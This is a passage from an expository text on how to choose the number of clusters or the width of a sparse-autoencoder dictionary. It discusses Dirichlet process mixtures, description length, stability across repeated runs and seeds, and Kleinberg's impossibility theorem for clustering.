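Some statisticians avoid choosing k by using a Dirichlet process mixture, which allows infinitely many components, and counting the clusters that appear in the data. Its prior assigns points to clusters one at a time. When i points already have clusters, the next one joins an existing cluster of size s with probability s/(i + α) and starts a new cluster with probability α/(i + α), where α is the concentration parameter. With α = 1, the expected number of clusters under this prior is about 5 for 100 points and about 10 for 10,000.

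In *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, Miller and Harrison (2013) applied a Dirichlet process mixture of normal distributions with the correct variance to data from a single standard normal distribution. They proved that the posterior probability of one cluster nevertheless tends to 0 as the sample grows.

A short calculation shows why. Compare a single cluster with all the ways of moving s of the n points into a second cluster. Multiplying the number of ways by the prior odds of each gives

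$$\binom{n}{s}\,\frac{\alpha\,(s-1)!\,(n-s-1)!}{(n-1)!}=\frac{\alpha\, n}{s(n-s)}\approx\frac{\alpha}{s}.$$

The data hardly change these odds overall. Moving the s points to a new cluster multiplies the likelihood by the ratio of their density in the new cluster to their density in the old one, which is close to the true density. This ratio averages 1 over data from the true density. The posterior odds of two clusters against one are therefore at least about α(1 + ½ + ⅓ + …). The sum can include as many terms as we like once n is large enough, so it grows without limit.

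*Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) extends the inconsistency result to many other component families and to a more general class of priors. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) explains that the general theorem combines a condition on the prior over partitions with one on the data and the likelihood of single clusters.

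The problem comes from a prior that keeps assigning probability to new clusters, and the analyst can change that prior. Miller and Harrison suspected that their result would still hold if α had a prior of its own. But Ascolani and colleagues show in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (2022) that, in the cases they cover, learning α from the data restores convergence to the true number of clusters.

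The calculation above suggests how. If all the points share one cluster, a small α fits best, and with a prior that is roughly flat near zero, the inferred α is about 1/ln n. The term α/s then tends to zero for each s. (A full proof also has to deal with second clusters whose size grows with n.) But this repair assumes the right component family. Cai and colleagues conjecture that when the family is wrong, the count diverges for Dirichlet process mixtures too.

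### Giving large samples less weight

Statisticians have proposed methods that are more robust when the assumed family is wrong, such as the coarsened posterior of Miller and Dunson. It conditions on the model producing data close to the observed data, rather than identical to it. A common approximation raises the likelihood to the power c/(c + n), where the user picks c. The n data points then carry less weight than c points normally would, however large n is.

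In the Laplace example with c = 50, extra components raise the log-likelihood by at most about 3.6 on average. BIC would require a gain of 5.9 to add a second component in a sample of 50, so one component remains the better choice at every sample size. With c = 1,000, a second component is worth adding.

The user therefore has to decide how large a departure from the Gaussian shape to ignore. An engineer who has measured a machine's errors may know enough to decide sensibly, but she can't decide from the points to be clustered alone, because slightly non-Gaussian points could come from one group with an unusual shape or from two overlapping Gaussian groups.

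### Counting the bits in a dictionary

We can also read BIC as the length of a message. An efficient code uses about −log₂ p bits for an item of probability p, and with n data points it is worth stating each parameter to a precision of about ½ log₂ n bits. Half the BIC, converted to bits, is therefore roughly the length of a message that sends the parameters and then the data. The principle of minimum description length (MDL) is to choose the model with the shortest total message, and it applies to dictionaries as well as mixtures.

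To send activation vectors with a dictionary, the sender transmits the directions once. For each input, she then transmits which latents are active and how strongly. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, give a rough upper bound for the cost per input,

$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 m),$$

where m is the width and B the number of bits for each weight. A wider dictionary usually needs fewer active latents for the same error, but more bits to name each of them.

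For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per weight, the bound is about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activation values directly would take 5,376 bits but would avoid the SAE's reconstruction error.

Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out the cost of the dictionary, because the sender pays it only once and it becomes negligible with enough data. This is reasonable for a dictionary of fixed width, but it fails for a dictionary with one latent per training vector. They put the cost of that extreme at 13,993 bits per token by counting every possible text of 128 tokens. (They seem to have multiplied 1,999 bits for the name by 7 bits for the weight. Adding the two, as the formula requires, gives 2,006.)

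An actual data set contains far fewer vectors. If it has a billion, identifying one takes 30 bits and encoding its weight takes 7, which is far fewer bits than the ordinary SAE uses. We can rule this dictionary out only by also counting the bits needed to describe its directions. Each direction takes another 5,376 bits and is used for a single input, while the ordinary SAE's directions add about 0.13 bits per input when spread over a billion inputs.

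### Colours and shapes in bits

Suppose the nine coloured shapes are equally likely. With the six simple latents, we need log₂ 3 bits to name the colour and log₂ 3 to name the shape, and with the nine composites we need log₂ 9 bits to name both at once. Both codes use 3.17 bits per object, but the sender also has to transmit six directions for the simple latents and nine for the composites. The total description is therefore shorter with the simple latents, although the sparsity penalty is lower with the composites.

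Peng and colleagues make a similar argument about words. Someone with a tiny vocabulary might coin "sidewalktree" for a common scene, but she would then need another word to cancel the sidewalk when describing a tree on its own.

The tie at 3.17 bits depends on a code that uses the fact that every object has exactly one colour and one shape. Ayonrinde and colleagues code each latent separately, because they think people must be able to understand each latent on its own. A latent that is active with probability p then takes H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which is its entropy. Each of six latents active a third of the time takes 0.918 bits, and each of nine latents active a ninth of the time takes 0.503 bits.

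| Code | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| One colour and one shape, coded together | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits |
| Each latent coded separately | 5.51 bits | 4.53 bits |
| The rough bound, without weights | 5.17 bits | 3.17 bits |

Under the separate code, using nine latents saves almost a bit per object. If each direction takes 5,376 bits, as in GPT-2, the total saving exceeds the bits needed for the three extra directions after about 16,500 objects. So the preferred dictionary depends on the code, much as a dendrogram depends on the linkage rule.

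Some composites that increase sparsity still make the separate code longer. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two features that can occur alone or together, and compare two latents with three, one of which stands for the combination. The three-latent version is always sparser. Suppose each feature is present in 10% of inputs. If the features are independent, two latents need 0.938 bits per input and three need 0.954. If they occur together in 5% of inputs, three latents need only 0.859 bits. Adding the composite therefore shortens the code only when its parts occur together often enough.

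A code can also exploit a hierarchy. If 10% of inputs mention dogs and 3% mention labradors, separate latents for labradors and for other dogs take 0.560 bits. Sending "dog" first, and then "labrador or not" only when there is a dog, takes 0.557, which is only 0.003 bits fewer. Ayonrinde and colleagues say that the hierarchical code is always shorter, whereas Dorrell proved that the sparsity penalty favors separate latents.

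### Two attempts to find the shortest description

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) suggested that features might be the parts in the simplest factorisation of the activations. If so, the measure of simplicity would both define a feature and give the right dictionary width. The report measured the total information in a dictionary and its weights by fitting a histogram to the numbers in each and adding up the bits. A wider dictionary tends to need more bits, but may allow sparser weights that need fewer.

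They tried this on synthetic data, made by randomly projecting sparse vectors into 32 dimensions. On a plot of error against total information, the curve "bounced" at the true number of factors, and dictionaries of that size gave the best trade-offs. They thought similar bounces in real data would be significant evidence for real features. The experiment shows that the method can recover the right number when such a number exists and the data have the form the method assumes.

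By October, Bricken and colleagues had stopped using total information as a guide to training SAEs. It didn't generally track how interpretable the latents seemed or how sparse they were. An SAE with hundreds of active latents and a low error could have less total information than a sparser SAE with a higher error. That is a good reason not to rank SAEs by total information alone, but because the errors differed, it doesn't show that the measure would fail among SAEs with the same error.

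In Ayonrinde and colleagues' method, MDL-SAEs, the user sets a maximum error and trains SAEs of various widths and sparsity levels that meet it. The user then rounds the weights as coarsely as that limit allows and selects the SAE with the fewest bits per input.

They tested it on the MNIST handwritten digits, with a squared error of 0.0150 and roughly 5 bits for each nonzero weight. The shortest description came at an intermediate width, where the latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Latents in wider, sparser SAEs resembled whole digits, and those in narrower SAEs resembled small fragments.

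Strokes are a sensible answer, and the result shows that description length can have a minimum on real data. But these SAEs were trained on images, not a network's activations, so the test doesn't show whether one width is best for a network. The best SAE also depends on the tolerated error. Someone who only wants to tell digits apart can accept a larger error than someone who studies handwriting, and may choose a different width.

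### Charging for directions and mixing concepts

Later work puts the cost of the dictionary into training itself. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025) adds a penalty for using a direction at all. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, this gave a lower error with fewer directions than an ordinary sparsity penalty. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) minimises

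$$\lVert X-DR\rVert^2+\lambda_1\sum_{i,j}|r_{ij}|+\sum_i\max_j|r_{ij}|,$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the weight of direction i on input j. The paper interprets the three terms as the costs of the errors, the weights and the directions. The last term counts only a direction's largest weight, so a direction used on a thousand inputs need cost no more than one used once. As the data grow, a pattern can therefore be rarer and still justify its own direction.

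Some researchers doubt that a short description is enough. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) study data made by adding up known concept directions. They measure description length by the number of active latents and leave out the dictionary. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that if each latent stands for a single concept, the average number of active latents plus the squared error equals the average number of concepts per input. For the coloured shapes, that sum is always 2. A dictionary of the nine composites uses one active latent per input and has no error, so its sum is 1.

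Like the sparsity penalty, this measure can therefore favour composites when concepts often occur together. A full code would also include the bits needed to describe the extra directions, so this doesn't refute description length in general.

Mencattini and colleagues also tested common measures of whether a latent stands for one concept. None clearly behaved as their theory requires, and a computationally demanding measure based on a language model's explanations did worse than far simpler ones. In the 2023 attempt, therefore, a mismatch between total information and interpretability counts against total information only to the extent that we can trust the judgement of interpretability.

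A code could also use whole subspaces as its units, as Dalili and Mahdavi proposed for SAEs. Suppose a feature's values cover a circle of radius 1, and we tolerate an error of 0.1. If each input activates one latent with weight 1, we need 32 latents and 5 bits to identify the active one. If we instead treat two perpendicular directions as a block and send the angle, we also need 5 bits per input, but the dictionary stores 2 directions instead of 32.

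Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, train dictionaries whose units are such blocks. On synthetic sums of curved and straight features, their units recovered each feature with an average $R^2$ of 0.93 to 0.97, compared with about 0.53 for a TopK SAE. On the vision model DINOv3, all three versions of their method described the activations in fewer bits than dictionaries of single directions, and the features they found typically had two to four dimensions. This is evidence that single directions are the wrong family for at least some of what the model represents. The user still has to decide how much error to accept, since reconstruction alone favours ever larger blocks.

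### Whether the best width grows with the data

If true features aren't exactly single directions, a dictionary of single directions is misspecified, and the best width might grow with the data as the number of Gaussians does. Cai and colleagues' theorem applies directly in one case, where the model assumes that every activation vector is one of m fixed vectors plus Gaussian noise of a known size. This model is both a dictionary with one active latent of weight 1 and a Gaussian mixture with m components. If the vectors lie around a circle before the noise is added, no finite m is right, though a large m can come very close. With a suitable prior, the posterior probability of every fixed m then tends to zero as data accumulates, so a researcher would report more and more latents even though the circle had not changed.

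She could prevent this by fixing the tolerated error instead. On a noiseless circle, 32 latents are enough for an error of 0.1 and 315 for an error of 0.01, however many points there are. The answer then depends on the tolerance she chooses, as it does with the coarsened posterior.

The theorem is only an analogy for ordinary SAEs. Several latents are active at once with varying weights, so an SAE is not a finite mixture, and researchers set the width before training instead of calculating its posterior probability. But the same cause of growth applies under any criterion where the benefit of an extra unit grows in proportion to the data and the penalty for it grows more slowly. Description length is such a criterion, because the sender transmits each direction only once.

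We can estimate the effect from the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to SAEs on GPT-4. At an error of 0.36, the formula allows either a million latents with 32 active or about 9.6 million with 16 active. With 7 bits per weight, the bound of Ayonrinde and colleagues gives about 862 bits per token for the narrower dictionary and 483 for the wider one. If we assume, for illustration, that each direction has 10,000 numbers of 7 bits, the extra directions take about 600 billion bits to encode, and the wider dictionary saves that many bits after about 1.6 billion tokens. For the same network and error, the wider dictionary therefore gives the shorter message only when there are more tokens than that.

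The network could still have a definite set of features despite this growth. If many of those features were rare, more data would justify more latents until the dictionary held the whole set. Researchers could look for a width at which the growth stops, but that width might be far larger than any they can train.

Even a short, definite list of features might not stop the growth. Suppose the coloured shapes consist of six features, but colour and shape are slightly dependent, so that coding each combination as a unit saves 0.01 bits per object over coding them independently. If each direction takes 5,376 bits, the nine composites give the shorter message after about 1.6 million objects. A better code could keep the six latents and record how often each combination occurs. The growth would then have come from wrongly assuming independence, even though the six directions were exactly right.

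## Agreement between repeated runs

Another way to choose k is to repeat the clustering on slightly different data and see whether the same clusters come back, rather than scoring one fit at a time as error curves and message lengths do. If the groups are real, the algorithm should still find them when a few points are removed. If k is wrong, the algorithm has to split or merge groups arbitrarily, and it may do so differently each time.

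In stability selection, the analyst draws many random subsamples, each with perhaps 80% of the points, and clusters every subsample with k = 2, k = 3 and so on. She assigns the left-out points to the nearest centre, so that every run partitions all the data. For each k she measures how well the partitions agree, then picks the k with the highest average agreement.

Cluster labels are arbitrary, so she compares pairs of points instead. Suppose there are N pairs in total, that one partition puts p of them together and the other q, and that both put the same a pairs together. The adjusted Rand index is

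$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{a-pq/N}{\tfrac12(p+q)-pq/N}.$$

The term pq/N is the number of shared pairs we would expect by chance. Identical partitions score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

Suppose 30 points form three tight clumps of ten, at 0, 10 and 20, and the analyst tries k = 2. K-means has to merge the middle clump with whichever outer clump has fewer points in the subsample, so about half the runs give one partition and half the other. These two partitions agree on 54% of the pairs of points, but their adjusted Rand index, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.07. With k = 3, every run returns the three clumps and the index is 1, so stability selection correctly chooses k = 3.

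### A wrong k that is perfectly stable

If the middle clump moves from 10 to 4, there are still three clumps, but with k = 2 every run merges the clumps at 0 and 4, because merging those at 4 and 20 would give an error 16 times as large. Two clusters are then as stable as three. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) gives a similar example, in which k-means is stable with two clusters on data that contain three.

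Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006), in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, proved that this is a general problem. They showed that stability for large samples depends only on the objective the algorithm minimises. If the objective has a single best solution, large samples all lead to it and the clustering is stable. If several solutions tie, small differences between samples determine which one the algorithm returns, so the clustering is unstable. Ties come from symmetries in the data, such as a middle clump exactly halfway between two others, and these symmetries may have nothing to do with the number of clusters. They concluded that stability is not well suited to choosing k. Ben-David, Pál and Simon, in *Stability of k-Means Clustering*, later showed that the number of best solutions completely determines whether the clustering is stable.

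Repeated runs can agree even when the data have no clusters. If points are spread evenly over an interval, k-means has only one best solution, which cuts the interval into k equal pieces, so every k is perfectly stable in the limit of large samples. If the points are spread evenly over a disc, k = 2 is unstable because a cut along any diameter is equally good. The interval therefore passes the stability test for k = 2 and the disc fails it, though neither has two clusters.

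### What smaller samples reveal

Ohad Shamir and Naftali Tishby replied that the theorem leaves out the useful part of the evidence. Real samples are finite, so some instability remains, and the rate at which it disappears as the sample grows can still depend on k.

When the interval is split with k = 2, the border between the pieces lies near the middle, but its exact position varies from sample to sample. About 3% of the interval changes sides between two samples of 100 points, and about 0.3% between two samples of 10,000. The disagreement shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so multiplying it by √n gives a steady value of about 0.33. For two well-separated clumps, the border falls in an empty gap, and even the multiplied disagreement goes to zero. Without the multiplication, the disagreement goes to zero in both cases, so its limit doesn't distinguish them, although they differ at every finite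 sample size.

This is a good reply to the claim that stability carries no information. It doesn't fully restore the original method, because the information is mostly about whether borders run through dense regions. For the three clumps at 0, 4 and 20, the borders are empty with both k = 2 and k = 3, so multiplying by √n doesn't distinguish the two values of k. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) found that having few points near the borders guarantees stability, but that the converse doesn't hold. They also argued that, without strong assumptions about the distribution, nobody can bound how far the stability measured on a finite sample is from the true value.

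The theorems of 2006 assume that the algorithm finds the best solution. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010), an overview of this literature, treats this idealised k-means separately from the actual algorithm, which can stop at a poor solution. Runs of the actual algorithm can disagree because they use different samples or different starting centres.

### ERICA

Statisticians still use stability, though some now claim less for it. In *ERICA*, Sorooshyari, Rivas and Tibshirani (2026) say they deliberately refer to the "appropriate" rather than the "correct" number of clusters. They also say that replicable clusters are necessary but not sufficient for a reliable finding.

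Their method clusters a random 80% of the points, assigns the other 20% to the resulting clusters, and repeats this 200 times. For each point, it records the share of assignments that went to the point's most frequent cluster. Averaging these shares within each cluster and then across clusters gives a statistic that equals 1 when each point lands in the same cluster every time.

They tested it on 10,000 points from four Gaussians in 100 dimensions, with centres evenly spaced along a line. K-means gave these results:

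| k | ERICA statistic |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.816 |
| 4 | 0.994 |
| 5 | 0.866 |
| 6 | 0.696 |

The 2006 theory explains the pattern. With two clusters, the single best solution joins the first two groups and the last two. With three, k-means has to merge one of three neighbouring pairs, and all three choices are equally good. Two clusters therefore score higher than the four that the researchers built into the data, even though the gap between the second and third groups is no wider than the others.

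Sorooshyari and colleagues expected this bias toward few clusters. Their rule picks the largest k whose statistic is at least as high as the statistic for k − 1, provided no cluster is empty. Here it picks four. Across 15 synthetic data sets, the rule found four clusters 14 times with k-means, 15 with Ward's method (a hierarchical method that keeps the error within clusters low), and 11 with single linkage.

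The rule corrects the bias by favoring finer partitions, which is a choice about granularity. Suppose each of our eight numbers 0, 1, 4, 5, 20, 21, 24 and 25 stood for a tight clump of measurements. Two, four and eight clusters would all be perfectly stable, and an analyst who tried as many as eight would choose eight under the rule. An analyst who wanted the two broad groups would have to ignore the rule.

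On real data, the answers varied more. Previous studies had used clustering to establish four molecular subtypes of breast cancer. Sorooshyari and colleagues analysed three collections of tumours, once with all 22,283 gene measurements and once with only three genes, using the same three clustering methods. None of the 18 analyses picked four. For one collection with all the genes, k-means gave five clusters, Ward's method two and single linkage six. These results are a good reason to doubt that the data contain four clear clusters, but there could still be four subtypes that differ in ways these measurements record poorly.

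### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

Researchers who retrain an SAE usually keep the data fixed and change only the random seed, which determines the initial weights. This is like restarting k-means from different centres. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust to the seed, but wider dictionaries have been less consistent across seeds.

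Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order. Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose matched them across each pair of SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

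SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%.

A similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees between two directions, so the low figures don't come from an unusually strict rule. Matches above 0.7 are still very unlikely to be accidents, because in the Pythia model's 768 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 32,768 other random directions would have a similarity of about 0.15.

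Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these were easy to interpret, including one that was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE usefully divides up activation space but does not give a complete list of the features the network uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly advises researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition among possibly many.

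### Why runs can disagree about real features

The practical advice is sound, but disagreement between seeds is weak evidence that a network has no true features. Runs can disagree for at least three reasons even if the network has them.

A dictionary may be too narrow to hold all the features. Suppose a network has 100,000 features, all equally common, and an SAE has room for 10,000. Two runs that each pick 10,000 at random will share only about 10% of their latents, although every latent in both is a true feature. With nine runs, about 43% of each SAE's latents would appear in none of the others. In practice, features differ in frequency, and we would expect runs to agree on the common ones. Paulo and Belrose found that the latents shared by all nine SAEs tended to be active most often. But they found that overlap fell as dictionaries got wider, which we wouldn't expect from this explanation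 alone.

Features can also share a small region of activation space. If three features lie in one plane, a point in the plane is a weighted sum of any two of them, so the data may not determine which directions to use. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues tested this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), using synthetic data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Twenty of the features lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds almost always learned the same latents for the other 80. They also found the same plane, but a latent in it had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run.

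Gerasimov and colleagues then trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These rarely repeated latents tended to respond to fragments of words and to punctuation, and removing them had little effect on the reconstruction. As in the synthetic test, the space they spanned was similar from run to run. But its effective dimension was roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, a much looser constraint than a plane. The researchers say this mechanism may not account for every unstable latent.

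The third possibility is that training fails. On the rectangle from the k-means example, a good start and a bad start lead to completely different pairings, but one is still better because its error is lower. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between SAEs to the same cause, since the loss has many local optima. If they are right, the disagreement comes from the training procedure, and one dictionary may still be better than all the others. Plascencia's synthetic data had a definite list of features, and training did not recover it in any run.

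Paulo and Belrose found that more training increased the overlap between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of latents that almost never reappear falls at first but levels off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. This rules out the simplest explanation, that researchers stopped training too early, but not optimisation failure, because a run that has settled in a poor local optimum will stay there, as k-means does on the rectangle. Comparing the losses of runs that disagree is a more telling check. If one loss is clearly lower, the run with the higher loss has failed. If they are equal, either the objective doesn't determine the directions or both runs have failed by the same amount.

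Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the SAEs' latents reappeared in other runs, although automatically written explanations of them could still score well. So the latents that reappear on the trained model seem to depend on what it has learned, not just on its architecture or the way SAEs work.

### Consistency as a goal

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers have given up on agreement too early. If latents change with every run, researchers have to label them again each time, and others can't check the findings. They accept that perfect agreement may be impossible, but think that even people who only want a useful decomposition should prefer a repeatable one.

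They measure the agreement of two dictionaries of width m, with directions $d_i$ and $d'_i$, by

$$\frac{1}{m}\max_{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\cos\!\big(d_i,\,d'_{\sigma(i)}\big)\right|,$$

where σ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents reached 0.80 on Pythia 160M. This doesn't contradict the 42% of Paulo and Belrose. A pair with a similarity of 0.6 adds 0.6 to this sum but doesn't count as shared under the threshold rule. Song and colleagues also used half the width and a different part of the network, and they selected the training settings that gave the most agreement.

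Similarity varied widely around the average. The rarest latents had a mean similarity of 0.51 to their partners, and the most common ones 0.96. Anyone looking for a rare but dangerous feature would therefore be relying on the least repeatable part of the dictionary.

The studies disagree about which SAEs are most consistent. Song and colleagues got the highest agreement from TopK SAEs and a variant of them, while Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues agree with Paulo and Belrose, as these results for GPT-2 show. (JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each latent.)

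| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Latents in at least 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% |

Part of the conflict may come from latents that almost never activate. Song and colleagues had many of these in their ReLU SAEs, and these latents lower the average because training hardly moves them from their random starting directions.

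### Whether agreement can identify the right width

Song and colleagues also suggest using agreement to choose the sparsity level, because it falls when too many or too few latents are active. One could try to choose the width the same way, and some of their synthetic results are encouraging. With 80 true features and 160 latents, the SAEs matched the true features well (0.95 on the same scale) but agreed with one another less (0.77), since runs used the spare latents differently. With 800 true features and only 80 latents, agreement fell to 0.60. In a smaller test where the width was exactly right, agreement was about 0.97.

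However, there is no sign of such a peak on real networks. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as TopK SAEs get wider and as more latents are active, so a researcher who maximised agreement would choose a narrow, very sparse dictionary that reconstructs the activations badly. This bias toward small dictionaries resembles the bias toward two clusters.

The number of latents that keep reappearing across runs depends on the method, so it is hard to take as the number of true features. In the SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues, which all had the same width and were trained on the same network, the count ranges from about 8,200 to about 13,300 depending on the type of SAE and the sparsity level. It would also change with the similarity threshold.

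Song and colleagues support their position with a uniqueness theorem. It assumes that every data point is an exact sum of at most ℓ directions and that no two different combinations of ℓ directions give the same point. If the data include enough combinations, any two dictionaries of the same width that meet these conditions are identical, apart from the order and scale of their directions. The theorem is a good reason to expect agreement under ideal conditions, but it only compares dictionaries of the same width, so it doesn't show which width is right.

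The coloured shapes show that agreement can even favour the wrong dictionary. Suppose again that every colour and shape is present at strength 1, and that the SAE has no offset. With nine latents and one active at a time, each object needs its own latent, so all successful runs find the same nine composites. With six latents and two active, the runs need not agree. If we add any small vector v to all three colour directions and subtract it from all three shape directions, every sum stays the same:

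$$(c_i+v)+(s_j-v)=c_i+s_j .$$

Successful runs can therefore return different sets of six directions, although the network has exactly six features. The nine composites agree more between runs because the data are too uniform. If colours and shapes varied in strength independently, the composites could no longer reconstruct every object, and shifting the six directions by v would no longer leave the sums unchanged.

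Runs can also agree for reasons unrelated to the network. K-means returns the same bad pairing of the rectangle's corners every time if it always starts from the same bad centres. Paulo and Belrose say that Google used one seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, and suspect that another team's success in matching latents between neighbouring layers depended on this. Peng and colleagues accept that different seeds give different features, and look for agreement across widths and training sets instead.

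## Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

None of the earlier methods (error curves, message lengths and repeated runs) gives a k that depends on the data alone, though a better rule may exist. Kleinberg's *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (2002) considers clustering methods in general. It lists three properties that one might want such a method to have and proves that no method has all three. Kleinberg compares this to Arrow's theorem, a similar result about rules for combining people's preferences.

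### The three conditions

Kleinberg's clustering function f takes the distance d(i, j) between each pair of n ≥ 2 points and returns a partition of the points. It doesn't take the number of clusters, k, or any other information about the points.

Scale-invariance requires that multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the partition unchanged:

$$f(\alpha d)=f(d)\quad\text{for all }\alpha>0.$$

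A method that groups towns one way in miles and another way in kilometres violates this condition.

Richness requires that f can return every partition of the points, given suitable distances. K-means with k = 2 fails this requirement because it can't return three clusters.

Consistency requires f to return the same partition when the distances change in ways that seem to favour that partition. Suppose f returns Γ for the distances d. If new distances d′ are no larger than the old ones inside each cluster of Γ, and no smaller between clusters, then f must return Γ again. For example, if f separates 0, 1, 4 and 5 from 20, 21, 24 and 25, it must keep the same two groups when we add 10 to each of the four larger numbers.

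The theorem is that for every n ≥ 2, no clustering function satisfies scale-invariance, richness and consistency together.

*On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior* (2017) points out that with two points, scale-invariance and richness already conflict. There is only one distance, and changing it only rescales the data, so a scale-invariant function must always return one cluster or always return two, while richness requires that both be possible. With three or more points, scale-invariance and richness are compatible, and the conflict appears only when we add consistency.

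### A partition and its refinement

Kleinberg derives the theorem from a stronger result that doesn't involve richness. One partition refines another if each of its clusters lies inside a cluster of the other. For example, splitting two groups of four into four pairs gives a refinement. He proves that a scale-invariant and consistent function can never return both a partition and a refinement of it, even if we change the distances between the points.

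Take eight points that form four pairs, with two pairs in each group of four. Suppose that f returns the two groups of four when points in the same group are 1 apart and all others are 10 apart. Suppose it also returns the four pairs when partners are 1 apart and all other points are 10 apart. Now consider these distances:

| | Partners | Same four, different pairs | Different fours |
|---|---|---|---|
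| New distances | 0.05 | 1 | 10 |
| The same, multiplied by 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 100 |

In the first row, distances within each group of four are at most 1 and distances between the groups are at least 10, so consistency requires the two groups of four. In the second row, the two points in each pair are less than 1 apart and points in different pairs are at least 10 apart, so consistency requires the four pairs. But scale-invariance requires the same clustering for both rows, so no such f exists.

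The general proof works the same way. If f returns a partition for some irregular set of distances, then by consistency it returns the same partition whenever the distances within clusters are small enough and those between clusters are large enough. Given a partition and a refinement of it, we can always find distances that meet these conditions for one before rescaling and for the other after.

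Richness requires many pairs of partitions in which one refines the other, since every partition refines the one with a single cluster. With four or more points, such pairs remain even if we exclude the two trivial partitions, which put all points together or each point in its own cluster. For example, the partition into four pairs would still conflict with the partition into two groups of four.

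A scale-invariant and consistent function cannot use the distances to choose how finely to divide a given hierarchy. Of any two partitions we get by cutting a dendrogram at different heights, one refines the other, so the function can return at most one of them, however we change the distances. It can still use the distances to decide which points belong together, and it can return different numbers of clusters. For four points a, b, c and d, it could return {a, b, c} and {d} for some distances, and {a, d}, {b} and {c} for others, because neither partition refines the other. Kleinberg proves that any collection of partitions in which none refines another is the full set of partitions that some such function can return.

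### Three ways to stop single linkage

Any two of the conditions are compatible if there are at least three points. Kleinberg shows this with single linkage, which keeps merging the two closest clusters, by changing the rule for when to stop. This is what happens with our eight numbers:

| Stopping rule | Clusters | Condition given up |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at two clusters | two groups of four | richness |
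| Merge only across distances up to 2 | four pairs | scale-invariance |
| Merge only across distances up to 10% of the largest distance | four pairs | consistency |

If we multiply all the numbers by 3, partners are 3 apart, so the rule with a fixed distance of 2 leaves all eight numbers separate.

The relative rule avoids this because its threshold grows with the data. The largest distance is 25, so the threshold starts at 2.5. If we move the four larger numbers 10 units to the right, the largest distance becomes 35 and the threshold 3.5, so the pairs merge into groups of four. The rule merged clusters even though we only moved clusters apart. The online exposition *Kleinberg's Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* gives a simpler case. With a threshold of half the largest distance, three points that are all 1 apart stay separate. If we stretch one distance to 2, all three merge.

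Each rule is sensible for some purposes. For example, an engineer who knows her machine's tolerance in millimetres should use that tolerance, and has no reason to want scale-invariance. Kleinberg suggests using the conditions to distinguish clustering methods by the trade-offs they make.

### Whether consistency is a reasonable demand

The theorem would matter less if one of its conditions were a mistake, and most critics have objected to consistency. Suppose f divides the eight numbers into four pairs, and we then move the four larger numbers a thousand units to the right. Most people would now see two groups, but a consistent function must still return the four pairs.

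Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, illustrate this objection with a picture of six good clusters. After a change that consistency allows, the same points divide more naturally into three. Ackerman and Ben-David accept that the change doesn't make the six clusters worse. But it makes the three clusters better, and consistency still requires the clustering function to return the original six.

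*High-Dimensional Wide Gap k-Means Versus Clustering Axioms* (2022) notes that the opposite can also happen, because consistency allows changes that create new clusters inside an old one. The proof above relies on such a change. Shrinking the distance between partners from 1 to 0.05 creates four obvious pairs, but consistency requires f to return the same partition as before.

One can defend consistency as the requirement that a method's answer not change when the evidence for it gets stronger. This defense is more persuasive when k is fixed, because finer and coarser partitions are then ruled out. But Kleinberg proves that k-means violates consistency for every k of at least 2.

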